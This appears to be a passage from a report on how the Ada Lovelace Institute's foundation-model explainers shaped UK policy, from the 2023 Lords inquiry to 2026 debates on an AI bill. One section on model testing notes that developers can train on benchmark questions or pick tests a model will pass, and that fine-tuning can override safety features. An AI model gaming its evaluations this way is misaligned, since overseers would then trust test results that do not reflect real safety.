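At the start of the hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Michael Karanicolas of the University of California, Los Angeles was asked to define AI, which would have been a natural point to use the explainer. He described systems that automate tasks and learn from data, and compared machine learning to an enormous engine for statistical inference. His definition covered AI as a whole and did not separate foundation models from narrow systems.

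The California copy is therefore evidence of a fairly remote link. Someone working for the Senate probably thought the briefing was useful, but a senator would have had to open it and follow a footnote to reach the explainer.

### The House of Lords inquiry

The Institute had a more direct opportunity to influence British legislators when Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy, testified on 17 October to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

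Birtwistle told the committee that many of the risks of foundation models come from decisions their developers make upstream. He said that the government's plans mainly covered the use of AI, and that very few regulators had the powers to look "up that value chain at developers". He also said that fine-tuning makes it harder for developers to see the risks that arise downstream.

Birtwistle's argument was close to that of Brown's paper and the July explainer, but he named neither. He referred to the new evidence review and to research the Institute had published that summer, which found that Britain's regulators were not yet equipped for the government's approach. The Institute had also sent the committee written evidence, and Lord Kamall asked about its claim that the government had set itself a harder regulatory task than legislators elsewhere had. Birtwistle replied that the main comparison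 was with the EU.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published the inquiry's report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. A box of key terms at the start of its account of the technology defines a foundation model as a type of AI that is trained on large datasets and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This definition is much closer to Stanford's than to the Institute's.

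The committee credits the box to the Alan Turing Institute, the House of Lords Library and Amazon Web Services. The Amazon source is a page called "What is compute?", which probably supplied only that term. The Library's briefing is dated 18 July 2023, one day after the explainer, so it is unlikely to have drawn on the explainer.

The committee also took its supply chain diagram from another source, the CMA's 2023 review of foundation models. The diagram starts with computing power, expertise and data, continues through training and fine-tuning, and ends with the apps that people use. It separates models that a company keeps in-house from those it offers through an API or releases openly. A second CMA figure shows how one company can own several stages. The committee used a diagram by the researcher Irene Solaiman to show the range of release options from fully closed to fully open.

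Neither the chapter that explains the technology nor the one on open and closed models cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, although the explainers cover both subjects. The Institute had given the committee written and oral evidence, so lack of contact was not the reason. But the committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of submissions. It could take its definitions from the Turing Institute's evidence and its diagrams from a regulator, whose work carries official authority.

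Some of the committee's recommendations fit the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument. The committee wanted the government to speed up its support for regulators, give some of them stronger powers to investigate and impose penalties, and review the law on liability. It also called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, which would place duties on developers. However, the other two witnesses at Birtwistle's session, from the Turing Institute and the trade association techUK, had also said that regulators needed more resources. The Turing Institute's Florian Ostmann had raised regulators' limited powers to gather information and enforce rules as well. The recommendations therefore don't show that the Ada Lovelace Institute persuaded the committee.

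A citation in the CMA's review would be better evidence of influence, because the Lords committee passed the review's figures on to a wider audience. The Lords report shows only that the CMA had drawn its own diagram, not what its staff had read. There is no confirmed citation of the three explainers in that review, in UK parliamentary research notes or in European Parliament briefings. The Ada Lovelace Institute's July explainer, however, cites a 2023 European Parliament briefing for a description of artificial general intelligence and its contrast with narrow AI.

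### Journalists and the public sector review

The Institute hoped the July explainer would give the media, policymakers and the public a shared vocabulary. No news story is confirmed to have used it or either of the other two texts.

The October publications attracted some professional attention. *Public sector use of AI guidance on use of foundation models*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarised the briefing's findings on how public bodies were using the technology. James's *Policy briefing* (2024) listed the document on Knowledge Hub, where people in public services share resources. The entry says that the briefing explains how to "create" foundation models, although it was mainly about using them and suggested that a public-sector rival to GPT-4 would probably not be worth the cost. Both pieces show interest in the briefing, but not that their writers had read the explainer.

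News coverage of the October review would need the same caution. The review opens with a shortened version of the explainer's definition, so a reporter could repeat the Institute's description of a foundation model without having seen the July text. The review omits the words "and general", so a close quotation can show which version the reporter used. Only a citation or a link could identify the source of a paraphrase.

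Without readership figures, nobody can tell how many people used the explainers without leaving a public record, as people often do with introductory texts. An official who learns from the July explainer what fine-tuning means has no reason to cite it in a memo six months later, and a teacher may assign it every year without putting the reading list online. Visitor numbers could show whether the explainers had hundreds of readers or hundreds of thousands, and records of where visitors came from could show whether anyone followed the footnote in the California copy.

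Even good traffic figures would measure visits to the explainers rather than their effects. One civil servant who used an explainer to draft a definition could influence policy more than ten thousand students who read it. To find evidence of such use, a researcher would need interviews, internal emails or early drafts.

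## What the Institute's later policy work took from the explainers

The explainers' influence is easiest to trace in the Ada Lovelace Institute's own later reports, which cite them. The Institute also kept the term "foundation model", the supply chain diagram, and the argument that a fault in a base model can spread to everything other companies build on it.

### New powers over model developers

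The Institute published *Regulating AI in the UK*, a policy briefing with 18 recommendations for the British government, on 18 July 2023, one day after the July explainer. A longer report with the same title accompanied the briefing.

Both texts respond to a white paper from March 2023, in which the government proposed to regulate AI through Britain's existing regulators and laws. Each regulator, supported by a central team, would apply five principles in its own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. A clear advantage is that a medicines regulator, for example, already knows what can go wrong in a hospital, which a new AI regulator would have to learn.

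The Institute objected mainly that many regulators look at a technology only once someone sells or uses it. The developer of a foundation model is further up the supply chain, so a regulator may be unable to reach the company that could fix a fault. The organisation using the tool may then end up responsible. The government had already conceded that some regulators might lack the legal basis to apply the principles.

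Recommendations 13, 14 and 16 name foundation models, and 7, 8 and 15 bear closely on them.

| Recommendation | What the Institute asked for |
|---|---|
| 7 | Common powers for all regulators, including powers to demand information and to impose safety requirements on developers before a product is on the market |
| 8 | Clearer liability law, with the risk shared proportionately along the value chain |
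| 13 | Money and parliamentary time for a law on foundation models |
| 14 | A review of what stops regulators enforcing data protection, equality and intellectual property law against foundation models |
| 15 | Pilot projects, such as a public record of AI failures, tests for harmful behaviour and monitoring of computing use |
| 16 | Compulsory reporting by developers, covering training data, in-house audits and the supply chain |

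Some of the supporting material comes from the explainers. In the longer report, the Institute refers readers to the July explainer for terminology, reprints the supply chain diagram and repeats that errors in a foundation model may affect any application built on it. The explainer's phrase "difficult – but important – to regulate" becomes "difficult – but necessary – to regulate". Both the report and the briefing cite Brown for the point about upstream developers.

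However, the Institute published the explainer and the recommendations a day apart, so it presumably drafted them at the same time. Their shared wording shows that the Institute had one position on foundation models, but not that the explainer led to the recommendations. Brown's paper is slightly more likely to have influenced them, because it appeared almost three weeks earlier.

The Institute's doubts about the word "frontier", raised in the explainer, reappear in its recommendation on reporting. It wanted the reporting duty to cover all powerful foundation models available in Britain, not only new or "frontier" ones. But it did not define "powerful", so a regulator would have had the same difficulty applying that word as applying "frontier".

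On liability, the Institute made much the same points as Brown about incentives and unequal contracts. It also appealed to the national interest, arguing that British AI companies would be left with the liability because they mostly work at the downstream end of the chain.

Much of the rest of the policy work has other origins. The Institute had already called for powers to inspect code and data in its 2021 report *Regulate to innovate*. The law firm AWO had supplied an analysis showing that people harmed by AI-assisted decisions often lacked adequate protection. In a survey by the Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 62 per cent of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The Institute mentions medicines, aviation and nuclear power only to argue for better funding, since regulation in those fields costs tens of millions of pounds or more a year.

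### How the public sector was using foundation models

For its October 2023 review, the Ada Lovelace Institute read academic and policy literature and held two roundtables, one with government product teams and one with industry and civil society. It also commissioned the AI Law Consultancy to search British legislation and guidance. These methods can show what people in government were trying, but not how common it was.

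The review also explains that the Institute had started with the term "general-purpose AI", following the European Parliament's draft, but found that usage was inconsistent and still changing. It settled on "foundation model" because Stanford had coined the term and the British government had adopted it. By October the government had already dropped the term from its taskforce's name, which weakened the second reason.

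Participants knew of demonstrations and prototypes, but of no live system available to large numbers of civil servants or the public. However, local authority leaders said many of their staff already used ChatGPT or Google's Bard informally at work, and one leader had discovered this at a staff away day. David Eaves of University College London compared this to when public servants began using Dropbox without telling their IT departments.

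The Institute reprinted the supply chain diagram and cited Engler and Renda, but its list of ways government can use a foundation model is shorter. A department can build a system itself, have a contractor build one, connect to a model through an API, or use a model inside ordinary software such as PowerPoint. The last route needs no technical work, can bypass formal procurement, and has no equivalent among Brown's seven supply chains.

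The legal survey, which ran from 27 June to 19 July 2023, gave the Institute evidence that the explainers had lacked. The consultancy found no British law that explicitly discussed foundation models or any of five related terms, including general-purpose AI and generative AI. Data protection and equality law still applied to these models. But a regulator that acts without clear legal powers can lose in court, and the Institute used this finding to repeat its call for common powers. The consultancy listed 21 bodies that had considered the new technology. The medicines regulator had gone further than most, saying that a language model developed for medical purposes would probably count as a medical device. Its developer would then need evidence that it was safe and worked as intended.

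The review also makes the argument about faults in the base model. The Institute says that the developer can best deal with many of the risks during training, this time citing a classification of risks by DeepMind researchers. It then explains how public bodies can put pressure on developers. A department buying a tool to summarise documents, for example, should ask how the supplier has dealt with racial and gender bias, and write ethical standards into the tender and contract.

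Industry representatives said public sector clients sometimes saw foundation models as "magic" and feared missing out, and government participants recalled the earlier excitement over blockchain. The Institute therefore advised officials to start with the problem they needed to solve before buying, and to compare each proposed use of a foundation model with older, better-tested tools that might work as well for less money. It also warned against depending on one supplier's data formats and cloud service, because switching would then be expensive. Some participants proposed a state-owned model, expected to cost £200 million to £1 billion, but the Institute thought this was poor value.

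The Institute also suggested compulsory independent audits before government deploys a foundation model, adapting a scheme from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Auditors would examine the developer's management, the model and the finished application separately. The Institute acknowledged that audits add cost and delay and cannot find every risk. An auditor also cannot decide a political question, such as whether a fraud detection system that makes fewer mistakes is acceptable if those mistakes affect different people.

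### What tests of a foundation model can show

Audits depend on tests, which were the subject of the Institute's next project. The Institute says one aim was to find out who in the supply chain should be responsible for evaluating a model. This applied Brown's question to testing. The digital department funded the project through UKRI, and had also helped to fund Brown's work.

For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), researchers reviewed the literature and spoke to 16 experts between January and April 2024. The experts came from model developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. The two main methods they discussed were benchmarking, which scores a model on a standard set of questions, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws.

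The Institute concluded that such tests help people understand a model but cannot show on their own that it is safe in real conditions. A developer can train a model on the test questions, or choose tests that the model is likely to pass. A model's safety also depends on who uses it, through what interface and with what other tools. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features.

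That last finding complicates the argument the Institute took from the explainer. The Institute cites the explainer for background and repeats its point that a failure in one foundation model could have cascading effects if hundreds of applications depend on it. But a good test result for the model doesn't carry over to those applications in the same way, so the software firm in Brown's recruitment example would have to test its own version too.

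The Institute also contrasts foundation models with aircraft and medicines, where established theory lets engineers and scientists infer from a test how a product will perform elsewhere. This contrast, which does not come from the explainers, helps explain why the Institute thought tests were at the time most useful for exploring risks, less useful for investigating a particular company, and least useful for licensing models before release.

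Interviewees said that test results did not always change what companies released. More recently, on 4 June 2026, the technology minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards after tests by the government's AI Security Institute, which had examined more than 30 models (Hansard, 2026). Lord Watson noted that Anthropic had also kept its model Claude Mythos from the public because of its dangerous capabilities, but added that a more profit-driven company might not do the same.

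Progress on social harms looks weaker. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, an analysis of 186 developers' release reports and 248 outside evaluations, found that developers' own reporting on subjects such as bias, privacy and labour was sparse and often superficial. It also found that their reporting on environmental impact was declining.

### From foundation models to AI in general

The Institute's later work on public services is mostly about AI as a whole. In *AI in the public sector*, a post addressed to a new government, the Institute complained that nobody in government had an overview of which AI tools departments were using or whether they worked.

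In 2025 the Institute returned to the subject with a briefing, *Learn Fast and Build Things*, based on six years of research. Say's article *Ada Lovelace Institute highlights issues for AI in public services* lists the need for clear terminology among the briefing's lessons. Clarifying terms was the purpose of the July explainer, but participants in the 2023 roundtables had also complained that overlapping terms confused senior staff, so the lesson has at least two possible sources.

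The Institute turned these lessons into four recommendations in May 2025. Harrison, in *Strengthening AI Foundations in the Public Sector*, lists them:

- a centre to collect evidence on which AI tools work
- stronger, compulsory use of the government's standard for publishing details of its algorithms
- a taskforce to help local councils buy AI that reflects public values
- money for research and public discussion about people's attitudes to AI

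None of these is specific to foundation models. The advice on buying continues the October 2023 review, and the proposed centre would provide the overview the Institute had found missing.

At the time, the technology department estimated that automation and simpler processes could save up to £36 billion. A year later, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reported the Institute's warning that such claims were shaping spending decisions and needed more rigorous support. The same month, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) covered the Institute's concern that AI governance still relied heavily on organisations assessing themselves. This continues the evaluation project's argument but shows little sign of the explainers' influence.

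### The dispute over a British AI law

Labour promised in 2024 to place binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, but two years later it had not legislated. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, called in the June 2026 debate for an AI bill covering every sector. As Hansard records, he quoted the Institute's description of the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones cited the Institute's finding that 89 per cent of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Neither peer mentioned the explainers, which did not cover public opinion.

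Of the speakers, the Bishop of Hereford came closest to the explainers' argument. He said regulation should address the underlying systems that power many familiar applications, but he did not credit the idea to anyone.

Baroness Lloyd replied that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use". She argued that AI has too many applications for one approach, and that existing regulators understand the risks and competition in their own sectors. In January the government had asked 19 of them to publish plans for enabling safe AI innovation.

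Other peers opposed a single regulator for different reasons. Lord Young thought more rules would favour large companies with compliance departments over start-ups. Lord Markham feared Britain would fall behind countries and terrorist groups that ignored such rules. Lord Harper also rejected a single regulator, but he supported a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt the AI principles. The Institute had recommended much the same duty in 2023, so the two sides were closer than they appeared in the debate.

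The Institute's own research on testing partly supports the minister, because it found that a model's safety depends on where and how people use it. But regulation at the point of use leaves a gap when the fault is in the model. Nineteen regulators might all find the same problem in products built on one foundation model, without any having the power to make the developer fix it.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, took the opposite view to the government's. The committee said that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its view that responsibility should sit with whoever can best prevent the harm resembles Brown's principle of efficacy, but this is weak evidence of influence, since the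 committee had more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions to draw on. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counted 20 recommendations in the report, including due diligence duties for developers.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not promise a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He also claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this was an overstatement, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material usually risks a civil lawsuit rather than a criminal charge.

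In October the government nevertheless proposed a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would cover upstream developers, as the Institute had wanted since 2023, but through a cyber security law.
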